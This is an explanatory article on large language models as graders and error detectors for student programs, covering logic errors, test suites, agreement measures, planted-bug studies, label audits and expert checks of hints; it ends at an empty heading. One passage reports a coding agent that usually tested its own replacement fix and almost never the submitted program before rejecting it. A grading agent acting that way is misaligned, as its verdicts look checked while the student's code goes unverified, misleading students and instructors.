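# Large language models as graders and error detectors for student programs

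## Grading and diagnosing student programs

Introductory programming courses teach through many small exercises, and somebody has to check the programs students submit. *Automated Identification of Logical Errors in Programs* (Hoq, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) uses records from one semester of a Java course at an American public university, in which 368 students submitted 57,670 programs for 50 exercises. Of these, 38,883 were wrong. About a quarter of the wrong programs did not compile, and the rest, nearly 29,000, compiled but failed at least one test. No teaching staff can read that many programs and explain each mistake, so universities have long used software to do part of the marking. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also tried using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind such chatbots, to find students' mistakes, explain them and propose marks.

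Most of the difficulty comes from logic errors, which let a program run but make it do the wrong thing. A syntax error breaks the rules of the language and produces a message that usually points the student to a line, but a logic error often produces no message. Alzahrani and Vahid (2021), in *Common Logic Errors for Programming Learners*, collected 166 common logic errors from 47 publications. One of their examples is the Java expression `(9/5)*c + 32`, which should convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 9/5 becomes 1 and the program gives the wrong temperature without an error message.

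### One function, four jobs

Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and a student submits this Python code:

```python
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
        return best
```

The plan is sound: remember the first number, go through the list, replace the remembered number with any larger one, and return the result. But the return statement is indented one level too far, which puts it inside the loop. *Lesson 4*, a Code.org lesson plan on array algorithms, explains that a return statement inside a loop stops the loop and exits the function immediately. The function therefore compares the first number only with itself before returning it. Given `[3, 8, 5]`, it sets `best` to 3 and returns 3 without reaching the 8. Given `[9, 4, 2]`, it returns 9, which is correct only because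 the largest number comes first.

Python compiles and runs this code without an error message because every line is syntactically valid. The same layout would not compile in Java, because the compiler must assume that the loop could run zero times, leaving the method without a return value. If the student then adds a second return below the loop, the program compiles but still has the same fault.

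Beginners often make this kind of mistake. Runestone Academy's *Common Mistakes*, a page from an older online Java textbook, lists returning from inside a loop before it has processed every value. The College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams in American high schools, reported related mistakes on its 2023 computer science exam, where the search for a free calendar slot in many answers returned too late, or returned −1 before checking all the necessary minutes.

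A grader may have to do any of four jobs with `largest`, and some are much harder than others. The easiest is to decide whether the program is correct. It is incorrect because it fails on the list `[3, 8, 5]`.

Locating the fault takes more work. In `largest`, the fault is the indentation of the `return` line, but even when everyone agrees on where a fault is, it may have several names. Alzahrani and Vahid's catalogue lists code wrongly placed inside a loop as a loop error and a misplaced return value as a function error, and the fault in `largest` fits both descriptions.

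A fault in a program can come from a misconception, which is a mistaken belief about how a programming construct works. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (Eckert and Kautz, 2026) catalogues the misconceptions that beginners show when they read loops. Some students assume that a loop with two statements in its body runs the first statement as often as the loop requires, and only then moves on to the second. This misconception could explain the fault in `largest`, because the student's code would be right if loops worked that way. But a student who knows exactly how loops run could submit an identical file after accidentally indenting a line one level too far. Hoq and colleagues list four causes of logic errors: misconceptions, a flawed strategy, a misreading of the task, and carelessness. They left misreading and carelessness out of their own study because separating those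 from the other causes requires knowledge of the student's state of mind.

A correct program or answer can hide a misconception. Eckert and Kautz asked students to predict the output of a loop that counts down from 10 in steps of four. A student who wrongly believes that a loop's first pass always runs, whether or not its condition holds, will still answer correctly because the condition holds at the start. *McMining* (2025), a work on the automated discovery of misconceptions, describes an example from written code, the belief that `return` needs parentheses around its argument. Code such as `return(x + y)` works, and without the student's reasoning nobody can tell whether the parentheses reflect that false belief or a stylistic habit.

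The remaining job is to assign a mark, which depends on the course's marking policy as well as the code. A rubric lists the marking criteria and the points for each. If a rubric gives two points each for the starting value, the loop, the comparison, the update and the return, `largest` earns 8 out of 10, but under an all-or-nothing rule it earns 0. A grader can therefore diagnose the program perfectly and still give the wrong mark if it doesn't follow the course's policy.

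### What a test suite can settle

An autograder is software that assigns marks to submitted programs by running tests, using a model, or both. The usual kind runs a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs, and reports either a pass or fail or the percentage of tests passed. Some tools only inspect the source text, but Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024), in *Automating Autograding*, describe running a program as the most effective way to assess what it does.

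Here is `largest` under a suite of four tests:

| Input | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[9, 4, 2]` | 9 | 9 | pass |
| `[5]` | 5 | 5 | pass |
| `[3, 8, 5]` | 8 | 3 | fail |
| `[-4, -1, -7]` | -1 | -4 | fail |

The function gets 50%. With only the top two tests it would get 100%, and the student would believe that the code works. On a list of *n* different numbers in random order, `largest` is right only when the biggest number comes first, which has probability 1/*n*, so with random lists of ten numbers it would pass about one test in ten. The student's understanding is the same in every case, so the percentage of tests passed is a poor way to assign partial credit.

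A failed test proves the program wrong on that input, provided the expected output is right, but passing every test proves the program right only on the inputs in the suite. The results also don't explain the error; the student learns only that the program returned 3 instead of 8. Tests don't assess style either. A program that sorts the whole list and takes the last element would pass all four tests, and a reader has to judge whether that is acceptable in a lesson on loops.

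Good test suites take work to write. Alkafaween and colleagues ask for several random inputs, the smallest and largest permitted values, and the exercise's edge cases. They had GPT-4 write suites for 26 exercises from a C course at the University of Auckland, then used them to test more than 25,000 student attempts. GPT-4's suites accepted most valid solutions, and for most exercises they were at least as thorough as the instructors' own. They also exposed ambiguities in some exercise texts.

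`largest` has such an ambiguity. It crashes on an empty list, which is a second fault unless the exercise guarantees at least one number. Ambiguities like this also affect research, because every study of a grader needs reference labels, the verdicts or marks against which researchers score the model's answers. These labels often come from an instructor's test suite. Hoq and colleagues, for instance, counted a program as correct if it passed every test. If the suite has too few tests or the exercise is vague, the label may be wrong, and a model that finds a real fault is then marked as mistaken.

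### Reading code and running it

Unlike a test suite, an LLM diagnoses a student's program by completing text. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes how the model completes a partial text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, conditioning each token on all the tokens before it. For grading, the partial text is the exercise, the student's code and an instruction to find any errors, and the completion is the diagnosis.

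A language model grades a program without running it. It can write out a trace of the program line by line, and prompting for this explicit reasoning reduces mistakes, but the trace is also generated text, and an error in one line can make everything after it wrong. However, the model can use information that a test result lacks. The names, layout and comparisons in the code indicate what the student was trying to do, so the model can point out that the approach is right but one line is in the wrong place.

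If the model can call a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the output as text, it can run `largest([3, 8, 5])`, see that the result is 3, and reason from there. It can also locate the fault by moving the `return` line and running the function again to check that the repair works. Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that popular chatbots had begun to use such tools. But somebody still has to choose the inputs, and a model that tries only `[9, 4, 2]` gets no evidence of a fault. The model also has to work out the correct answer for each input from the exercise text. Running the program helps little with the other two jobs, because the output doesn't show what the student believed or how the course awards marks. A result for a model that only read the code therefore may not hold for the same model with an interpreter.

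### Measures

Judging a correct program faulty is a false alarm, and judging a faulty program correct is a missed error. Some papers call these mistakes false rejections and false acceptances.

A hallucinated error is a fault that a model reports but the code does not contain. It can occur without a false alarm, because the program may have a different fault. Suppose a model correctly judges `largest` faulty but blames the comparison, which it says should be `>=`. That change would not affect the result, so a student who made it would still have a faulty program. A study that scores only verdicts would count this answer as a success.

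For marks there are three common measures. Correlation (*r*) shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, whatever their level. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between two graders' marks, ignoring direction. Severity bias is the average amount by which a grader's marks lie below or above those of the human graders. Some invented marks out of 10 for four programs show how far these can come apart:

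| Grader | Marks | Correlation with human | Mean absolute error | Severity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4, 6, 8, 10 | | | |
| Model A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 below |
| Model B | 6, 4, 10, 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |

A high correlation alone is weak evidence that a model's marks are usable. Model A ranks the students perfectly but marks them all too low, which a course could fix by adding two points. Model B has no bias on average, but it marks some students too high and others too low, and no single adjustment will fix that.

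Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For example, two graders might each pass 90 of 100 programs and agree on 92. Graders who passed 90% at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is only (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

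Run-to-run stability is how consistently a grader gives the same mark when it grades the same work again. It is separate from accuracy, because a grader can give the same wrong mark every time.

### The claim about supervision

Hoq and colleagues expressed a common view in 2025 when they wrote that recent studies have explored LLMs for identifying logical errors and misconceptions in student programs, "but require expert supervision". Expert supervision here means that an instructor or a teaching assistant (TA) checks the model's output and can change it. A TA is a student or junior teacher who marks work and helps in a course. Later in the paper, they wrote more mildly that without supervision and explainability, LLMs "might suffer" from hallucination and related problems. Both statements are part of their argument for a different kind of detector, a neural network they trained on student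 code, and neither reports a finding of their own.

Two studies report encouraging results for using language models to identify errors in student programs. Fwa (2024), in *Experience Report*, gave ChatGPT students' code from two lab tests along with a model solution, and reports 93.3% accuracy in identifying errors. Fwa considers this high enough to give instructors an overall picture of their students' common errors, which requires less accuracy than telling each student what went wrong. Lee, Jeong and Kim (2024), in *Improving LLM Classification of Logical Errors by Integrating Error Relationship into Prompts*, asked GPT-4 to check 86 faulty programs for ten types of error, one type at a time. GPT-4 recognised the right type in 74 programs. It also reported wrong types about 13% of the time, which comes to roughly one per program, since each was checked for nine wrong types. Because all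 86 programs were faulty, the study could not measure how often GPT-4 reports errors in correct programs. Both studies used models that are now outdated.

The evidence for caution comes from two other papers, neither of which tested a model on student programs. In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied feedback on written project reports from a graduate software course. They trained BART, an older and smaller language model, further on 434 reports paired with the instructor's comments, and gave GPT-4 five such pairs in its prompt. Both models wrote feedback on reports from a test set of 50. Human annotators judged each sentence and found hallucinated content in 27.1% of BART's feedback and 23.5% of GPT-4's.

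Jia and colleagues divide these hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic ones contradict the report, such as advice to add a table of contents to a report that has one. Extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by the report, such as a complaint about small screenshots when the system received no images. GPT-4 produced more of the extrinsic type (13.7% against 9.8%), and BART produced more of the intrinsic type. Two annotators' judgments were reasonably consistent, with a kappa of 0.69 on a larger set of 1,430 sentences from the BART system.

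These figures do not transfer easily to code. An extrinsic hallucination can even be true, as when the font in a screenshot really is too small, whereas a hallucinated error in a program is false by definition. Missing images also caused some of the trouble, and a six-line function has no images. However, GPT-4 tended to open with an accurate summary of the report, which lowered its percentage without helping the student. Most importantly for the claim, Jia and colleagues never compared instructor-checked feedback with unchecked feedback. They showed that some kind of check is needed, but not whether a busy instructor would provide a good one.

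Xu and colleagues argue mathematically that every LLM must hallucinate on some problems, and they call for external aids, such as human control, in safety-critical decisions. Their argument doesn't establish an error rate for any particular task, so an LLM could still grade beginners' exercises better than a tired TA.

The claim needs several kinds of evidence. Experiments with planted bugs, which researchers put into correct programs at known locations, test whether models can find errors and how often they raise false alarms. Expert checks of feedback on real student code test the same skill where faults overlap and nobody knows the answer beforehand. Misconception studies help show whether a model can infer a student's mistaken belief from the code. Analyses of why models hallucinate errors address whether the weakness is temporary or lasting. Comparisons with human marks and repeated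 grading test models as graders, a role that Hoq and colleagues' sentence doesn't mention but that instructors now want the same models to fill. Trials with students show whether the feedback helps anyone learn. Supporting the word "require" takes trials with instructors and TAs, because supervision protects students only if the supervisor notices the model's mistakes.

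## Experiments with planted bugs

In an experiment with planted bugs, the original program can serve as a matched correct case for counting false alarms. Some changes, such as replacing `>` with `>=` in `largest`, do not create a bug because they leave the result unchanged. No general method can detect all such changes, so *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a collection of debugging tasks for language models, keeps a planted bug only if it makes the program fail its tests.

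### Students and GPT-4 on the same three functions

In an early experiment of this kind, *Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023) compared 964 students in a first-year C course with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, but the imbalance in their errors also appears in later work.

The experiment used three short functions, each with one loop over an array. One returned the largest value (like the `largest` example), one counted zeros, and one averaged the negative values. Each function had a correct version and three versions with a single planted bug (a wrong operator, a wrong expression, or an access outside the array). The students were told that the code might be correct, and they described what each function was meant to do and then listed any errors. Each model answered 30 times per version, across three prompts and two randomness settings.

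| | Planted bugs found | Correct programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 34.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | 99.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-4 found almost every bug but also reported errors in most of the correct programs. The paper's figure of 42.2% for correct code may be too high, because its own table of counts shows GPT-4 passing correct code in 19 of 90 answers, or 21%. All 19 were about the function that finds the largest value, and every answer about the other two correct functions reported at least one problem.

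The scoring rule explains part of this contrast. Four researchers read the answers. For a buggy program, they marked an answer right if it named the planted bug, even among several wrong ones. For a correct program, they accepted only a blank answer or a statement that there were no bugs. A grader that lists every bug it can think of will therefore score very well on buggy programs and very badly on correct ones. GPT-4 tended to list about 1.7 more bugs per answer than the students did. Its 99.2% score does not measure how many hallucinated errors it listed alongside the real ones.

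The rule also favoured the students, because a student who gave up and left the answer blank got credit when the program was correct. When MacNeil and colleagues removed the blanks, the students' rates on the three correct functions fell to 79.6%, 89.8% and 60.0%, but were still better than GPT-4's.

Many of GPT-4's complaints were not about logic errors. In one answer it listed six "bugs" in the correct zero-counting function, including missing comments, missing header files and an inconsistent name. The researchers thought that two of the six, a missing check for bad arguments and a possible integer overflow, could cause trouble when the program runs. One of the three prompts had asked for "potential problems" as well as bugs, which partly explains the extra complaints. The researchers had also labelled the averaging function correct, although it divides by the number of negative values,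 which is zero if the array has none. A model that pointed this out would have been marked wrong. The experiment shows that GPT-4 reported too much for a beginner, but the results don't distinguish invented faults from quibbles or from real faults in unusual cases.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether a program meets a written requirement, yes or no. They used more than 700 pairs of correct and buggy Python programs from three public collections: HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs. The models read one program at a time and could not run it. One prompt asked only for the verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the verdict was no.

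The models rejected more programs when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) calculated from their results that false alarms averaged 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt and 60.7% with the fullest one. Missed errors fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The trade-off was especially poor for GPT-4o. On the 164 HumanEval pairs, the number of buggy programs it missed fell from 4 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

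The effect varied by model. Mistral Small, an open model, raised fewer false alarms on all three collections when it had to explain its verdict, and more when it also had to supply a fix.

When the models answered only yes or no, their false-alarm rate averaged above 40%, which would rule them out as unsupervised graders. But that figure depends on whether the programs treated as correct really are correct. Jin and Chen acknowledged this assumption, noting that the tests may be incomplete and that a requirement may allow more than one reading.

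### Checking the labels

In November 2026 Farrag repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts, and found that the assumption often failed. The MBPP tests in the released code had never run. Each one had this form, shown here with `largest` as the example:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([3, 8, 5]) == 8
```

Python stores this definition but runs none of its tests until another line calls `check(largest)`. The released code had no such line, so every program that loaded counted as passing. All 533 correct MBPP programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the correct programs passed and none of the buggy ones did.

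The 533 MBPP pairs also came from only 91 exercises, so each correct program appeared about six times, and one bad label could count against a model repeatedly. Eight of the programs labelled correct were faulty, and together they appeared 46 times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told the models to ignore. Once the indentation was repaired, 28 of these programs were correct, so a model that followed the instructions and accepted them was scored as having missed an error.

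Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available, dropped those whose labels the results contradicted, and added Java translations of the HumanEval programs. This left an audited set of 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. A further check compared disputed programs with their written requirements and reviewed every "correct" program that a model had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt. In total, 79 of the 424 programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs. For example, one exercise is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The labels that remained after these checks are called adjudicated below.

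The replication used six current models from six companies, all small or fast ones, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Changing the labels made a large difference to their results:

| Models and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explain and fix | Missed errors, verdict only | Missed errors, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
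| Six newer models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The top two rows use the same programs, prompts and scoring, so the difference between them comes mostly from the models, though some settings also changed. The newer models rejected about a third as many programs labelled correct. The bottom two rows score the same answers twice, so the improvement between them comes only from the labels. The audited row also includes the Java programs, so better labels don't fully explain its difference from the row above.

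Many of the "hallucinated" faults were therefore real. On the audited labels, the six models raised 406 false alarms that came with a usable fix. Only 121 of these concerned programs still considered correct after adjudication, so about 70% of the apparent false alarms were about defective programs. A model can reject a defective program for a bad reason, so Farrag examined 39 programs that the check of rejected code had newly shown to be defective. In 29 of them, at least one model had identified the actual defect.

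The 5.9% false-alarm rate is also provisional. It may be too high because it includes 29 rejected programs for which the exercise was too ambiguous to settle who was right. It could also be too low, since the search concentrated on programs that models had rejected, and defective programs that every model accepted may still be counted as correct.

The false-alarm rates also depend on what a course counts as correct. In 29 of the programs removed from the correct set, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit, for example when a Java integer overflows. Most instructors of a first course would probably accept such a program. If these programs count as correct, the false-alarm rates rise to 5.0% for verdicts alone and 8.7% for verdicts with explanations and fixes.

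The fuller prompt still increased false alarms after all of this, although by less. On the adjudicated labels, it added 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2). On the released labels, the relative increase was similar in the two studies, with false alarms multiplied by 1.45 in the original and 1.37 in the replication. Newer models seem to have the same tendency at a lower level.

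### The explanations and the fixes

After a program is correctly rejected, the student needs a useful explanation. One of the QuixBugs programs should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers but never finishes. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that every later call would repeat the same arguments. Its fix moved the remainder to the second argument, and the repaired function returned 7.

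Most reviews of buggy programs were of similar quality. In 99.5% of the correct rejections, the explanation identified the planted change, and in 93.1% the proposed fix passed the exercise's tests. Only 85.1% of the fixes passed on the two strongest test suites, so some of the other fixes probably passed only because their tests were weak. Models judged the explanations, with no human readers. They did well on control cases, including 30 explanations that Farrag had rewritten to blame the wrong line.

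Jin and Chen had reported much lower figures for diagnosis, with explanations matching the type of the planted bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because naming a bug's type is different from locating the bug. In one of their examples, a function meant to count digits has the loop condition `n != 12`. The model correctly blamed that condition and described the incorrect output, but called the bug missing logic, whereas the benchmark's category was a misused value. The student would still have known which line to look at, but a study of common errors across a class would have put the mistake in the wrong category.

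Models also proposed 121 fixes for programs that were still considered correct after adjudication, and 35 of these fixes (29%) failed the tests or did not run. A student who trusts a false alarm and copies the suggested code therefore has a fair chance of breaking a working program.

### Showing the model what the code does

Running the program should prevent some false alarms. Farrag tested this by running each program on the exercise's own examples and adding the returned and expected values to the prompt. False alarms fell by only 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels and by 0.4 on the adjudicated ones, and the latter change was too small to distinguish from zero. Missed errors fell by half a point.

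Many defective programs pass the examples in their exercises. The disputes were often about inputs that the examples left out, such as very large integers, negative arguments and arrays with repeated values.

An agent that can run code could choose its own inputs. In a side experiment, Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which could use Python and ran GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model than the six small ones. Codex flagged all 157 buggy programs, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The six small models, which could not run code, rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs with the same prompt.

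The tools may not have helped because Codex rarely tested the submitted program. According to the session logs, it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. It ran the program as submitted only once. A fix that passes its tests works, but this doesn't show that the original was broken. One agent with one setting is weak evidence, and because these are audited labels, some of the 26 rejections may have been justified. The result is still a reason to tell a grading agent explicitly to run the student's code before changing it.

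Jin and Chen had already proposed a more disciplined way to use execution, a filter that runs each rejected program and its proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs generated by a model. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically, which means the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. The filter cut the average false alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased missed errors.

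In the replication, the filter overturned only 62 of 195 rejections of audited correct Python programs, mainly because many of the other rejections were justified. In 82 cases, the program and the fix gave different outputs for some generated input. That input was valid in 64 of these cases, and the written requirement supported the fix in 57 and the "correct" program in 2.

A course could use such a filter before showing feedback to a student. The filter needs a test suite and a way to generate valid inputs, and it cannot be used when a model gives a verdict without a fix.

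### Differences between models

The six models behind these averages differed widely. With the explain-and-fix prompt and audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Larger models rejected fewer correct programs than small ones from the same families: Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, while Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4% and Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%. Many of the audited false alarms were about real defects, so a model's low rate could come partly from overlooking such defects.

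Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found an even wider spread of false-alarm rates on hardware designs written in Verilog. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, with labels confirmed by simulation. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for the older GPT-4.1. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 10.8% of the audited correct programs when asked only for a verdict. A false-alarm rate depends on the programs, labels and prompts as well as the model, so a course can't take it from a published table.

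Accuracy also depends on whether the model gives its verdict or its reason first. Mahmud's default format put the verdict first, as did the prompts of Jin and Chen. In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Putting the reason first and telling the model to trace the code raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict did not help. Results changed little for models that already reason at length before answering, so this is mainly an easy fix for weaker models.

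### How often a flag is right

An instructor who sees that a model has flagged a program wants to know how likely it is to be faulty. That depends on the class as well as the model. Let *p* be the share of submitted programs that are buggy, *m* the missed-error rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Among all submissions, the model correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of flags that are right is therefore

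*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 10 programs in 100 are buggy. In the experiment by MacNeil and colleagues, GPT-4 missed 0.8% of the bugs and raised false alarms on 57.8% of the correct programs. At those rates it would flag 9.9 of the 10 buggy programs and 52 of the 90 correct ones, so about 16% of its flags would be right. If it left just 21% of the correct programs unflagged, as in the paper's table of counts, 12% would be right. The six models of 2026, asked to explain and fix, also missed 0.8% of the bugs, but their false-alarm rate on adjudicated labels was 5.9%. They would flag the same 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about 65% of their flags would be right.

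| Share of programs that are buggy | GPT-4 | 2026 models, verdict only | 2026 models, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 75% | 65% |
| 30% | 42% | 92% | 88% |
| 60% | 72% | 98% | 96% |

The bottom row is close to the Java course of Hoq and colleagues, where about 60% of the programs that compiled failed a test, counting every attempt students made. The top row is more realistic for final submissions in a course where students can see their test results, because most of those programs will be correct. The same model can therefore be useful while students practice but unreliable for grading their finished work.

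The columns are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different programs and prompts. GPT-4 was asked to list everything wrong, while the newer models answered a yes-or-no question. With the audited labels instead of the adjudicated ones, only 41% of the explain-and-fix flags would be right if 10% of programs were buggy. A flag counts as right whenever the program is faulty, even if the model identifies the wrong line.

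### Planted bugs and natural ones

The formula also takes the missed-error rate from planted bugs, which may be too easy. Mahmud tested this with two faulty versions of each of 42 designs: one with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator, and one with a natural bug that a language model had made while trying to write the module. Across the twelve models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones. Planted bugs may be easier to catch because each is one odd token in otherwise good code, while a natural bug, like a student's, sits in code that its author wrote to look right.

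Farrag's study allows a similar comparison, because some of its reference programs had defects that nobody had planted. Six models each reviewed 79 such programs with the explain-and-fix prompt, for a total of 474 reviews. Judging from the paper's counts of fixes, they flagged the program in about 285 of these reviews, or 60%. With the same prompt, the same models flagged over 99% of the planted bugs. The 60% figure is probably too high, since most of these defects were found because some model had objected to the program. The 0.8% missed-error rate doesn't include the misses on these 79 programs, because Farrag removed them from the correct set without adding them to the buggy one.

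Most of these were subtle faults that the benchmark's authors and its tests had missed. A beginner's misplaced `return` inside a loop is easier to see, so 40% would be far too high an estimate of the missed-error rate for ordinary student work. But the figure does suggest that the models' near-perfect record depends on the kind of bug.

The variety of planted bugs also matters. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* that the usual collections are small and full of similar bugs. They used a language model to plant a wider range of bugs, and 13 open models consistently repaired fewer of these than of the bugs in older collections. Repairing a bug is harder than noticing it, so the result bears only indirectly on grading.

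Programs in these benchmarks also differ from student programs whichever bugs are planted. A competent programmer wrote the original, the buggy version usually has one fault, and the exercises have been public for years, so they may be in the models' training data. A student's program may have several faults that interact, or follow a plan that no reference solution uses. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes programs that students submitted on a university's internal network, which could not have been in any model's training data.

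## Expert checks of feedback on real student code

In an expert check, a model diagnoses programs that students submitted for a course or on a practice site, and instructors or TAs judge the statements in each diagnosis. They usually ask whether a statement is true, whether it points to the right line, whether the diagnosis covers all of the program's faults, and whether a beginner could use it. A model might correctly explain that the `return` in `largest` ends the loop too early but still fail on usefulness because it also gives a corrected function, which leaves the student nothing to work out.

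Student programs are messier than programs with a planted bug. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023), Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues sampled 150 help requests from an online course at Aalto University in Finland. The teacher responsible for the course read the code behind each request and found 275 issues, with an average of 1.9 per program and a maximum of six. Logic errors appeared in 72% of the programs and problems with input or output in 34%.

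A few students had barely started. One student's program was supposed to average a series of long jumps, but it contained only a line that read a number without storing it and the start of an infinite loop. GPT-3.5 replied that the student was on the right track, listed everything that was missing and supplied a complete solution. Hellas and colleagues judged such replies unsuitable because they didn't focus on what a student at that stage needs. Experiments with planted bugs can't reveal this weakness because the programs they use are always nearly finished.

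Expert judgment is slow, so samples are small, and experts disagree. In *Generative AI for Programming Education*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) had two experienced Python tutors judge hints for 25 buggy programs from a public practice website. A good hint had to be correct, informative and easy to understand without giving away the fix, and its accompanying explanation also had to be correct. On average the tutors approved 66% of GPT-4's hints, but the published standard error implies that one approved 14 of the 25 and the other 19. With so few programs, a gap of ten percentage points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

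### What was wrong with 190 hints

Silva and Costa (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Automated Feedback Generation*, counted the faulty hints and recorded what was wrong with each. They took 45 Python solutions to five introductory exercises from an online grading system, which had accepted 19 and rejected 26. Four models, all now outdated, judged whether each solution was correct and listed hints, each with a line number and an explanation. Two teaching assistants sorted the hints into five categories and settled their disagreements by discussion.

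| Hint | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right line, right explanation | 36 | 28 | 33 | 23 | 120 |
| Right line, wrong explanation | 2 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| Right explanation, wrong line | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Hallucinated error | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| Real error, wrong line and wrong fix | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 49 | 44 | 48 | 190 |

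The TAs rated 63% of the hints accurate and complete. "Complete" means that a hint gave both the line of the error and a correct explanation. Silva and Costa did not count errors that a model failed to mention, so a model that gave one good hint for a program with three faults would still get a perfect score on it.

The accuracy of a model's verdicts was a poor predictor of the accuracy of its hints. GPT-4o mini had the least accurate verdicts (84% correct, compared with 89% for GPT-4o), but 73% of its hints were fully correct, compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

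The 63% also overstates the models' accuracy, because it covers only programs that they had rightly judged faulty. Each model rejected between four and seven of the 19 correct programs. Together they raised 21 false alarms in 76 verdicts on correct programs (28%) and missed 2 errors in 104 verdicts on faulty ones. The experiments with planted bugs showed the same imbalance. In several false alarms, the model claimed that a program printed its result in the wrong format when the format was right. The TAs did not classify the hints that came with false alarms. If the models gave as many hints for those programs as for the others, a little under two each, the share of fully accurate hints would fall to about 52%.

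The 45 solutions came from only five students, some of whom submitted several attempts at the same exercise, and the four models reviewed the same programs. The 190 hints are therefore far from independent. Silva and Costa conclude that the models handled surface errors well but often missed deeper mistakes in reasoning. They don't break the hints down by type of error, so this conclusion can't be checked against their figures.

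### A right verdict with the wrong cause

A hint with the right line and the wrong explanation is hard for a beginner to catch, because the line really is at fault. Phung and colleagues give an example from an exercise on palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. The student's function began like this:

```python
if len(S) % 2 != 0:
    return 0
```

These lines reject every string with an odd number of letters, including "aba". ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, correctly judged the program faulty and identified this condition as the cause, but said it should check for an even length. Following that advice would make the program accept "aba" but start rejecting "abba".

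GPT-4 identified the real cause of the error and then added a false one. The function compared letters from the two ends of the string using the index `-i - 1`, and GPT-4 claimed that this index becomes positive halfway through. The index stays negative because `i` starts at zero and only grows. One human tutor wrote a single sentence pointing out that a string with an odd number of letters can also be a palindrome, and gave "aba" as an example.

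A model can also propose a working fix but misinform the student about what caused the error. *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4* (Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth, 2024) describes a student's Java program in which GPT-4 Turbo found and corrected the faulty method. The model told the student that the program had read past the end of an array, but the program had actually tried to use an object that did not exist.

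### How earlier models did

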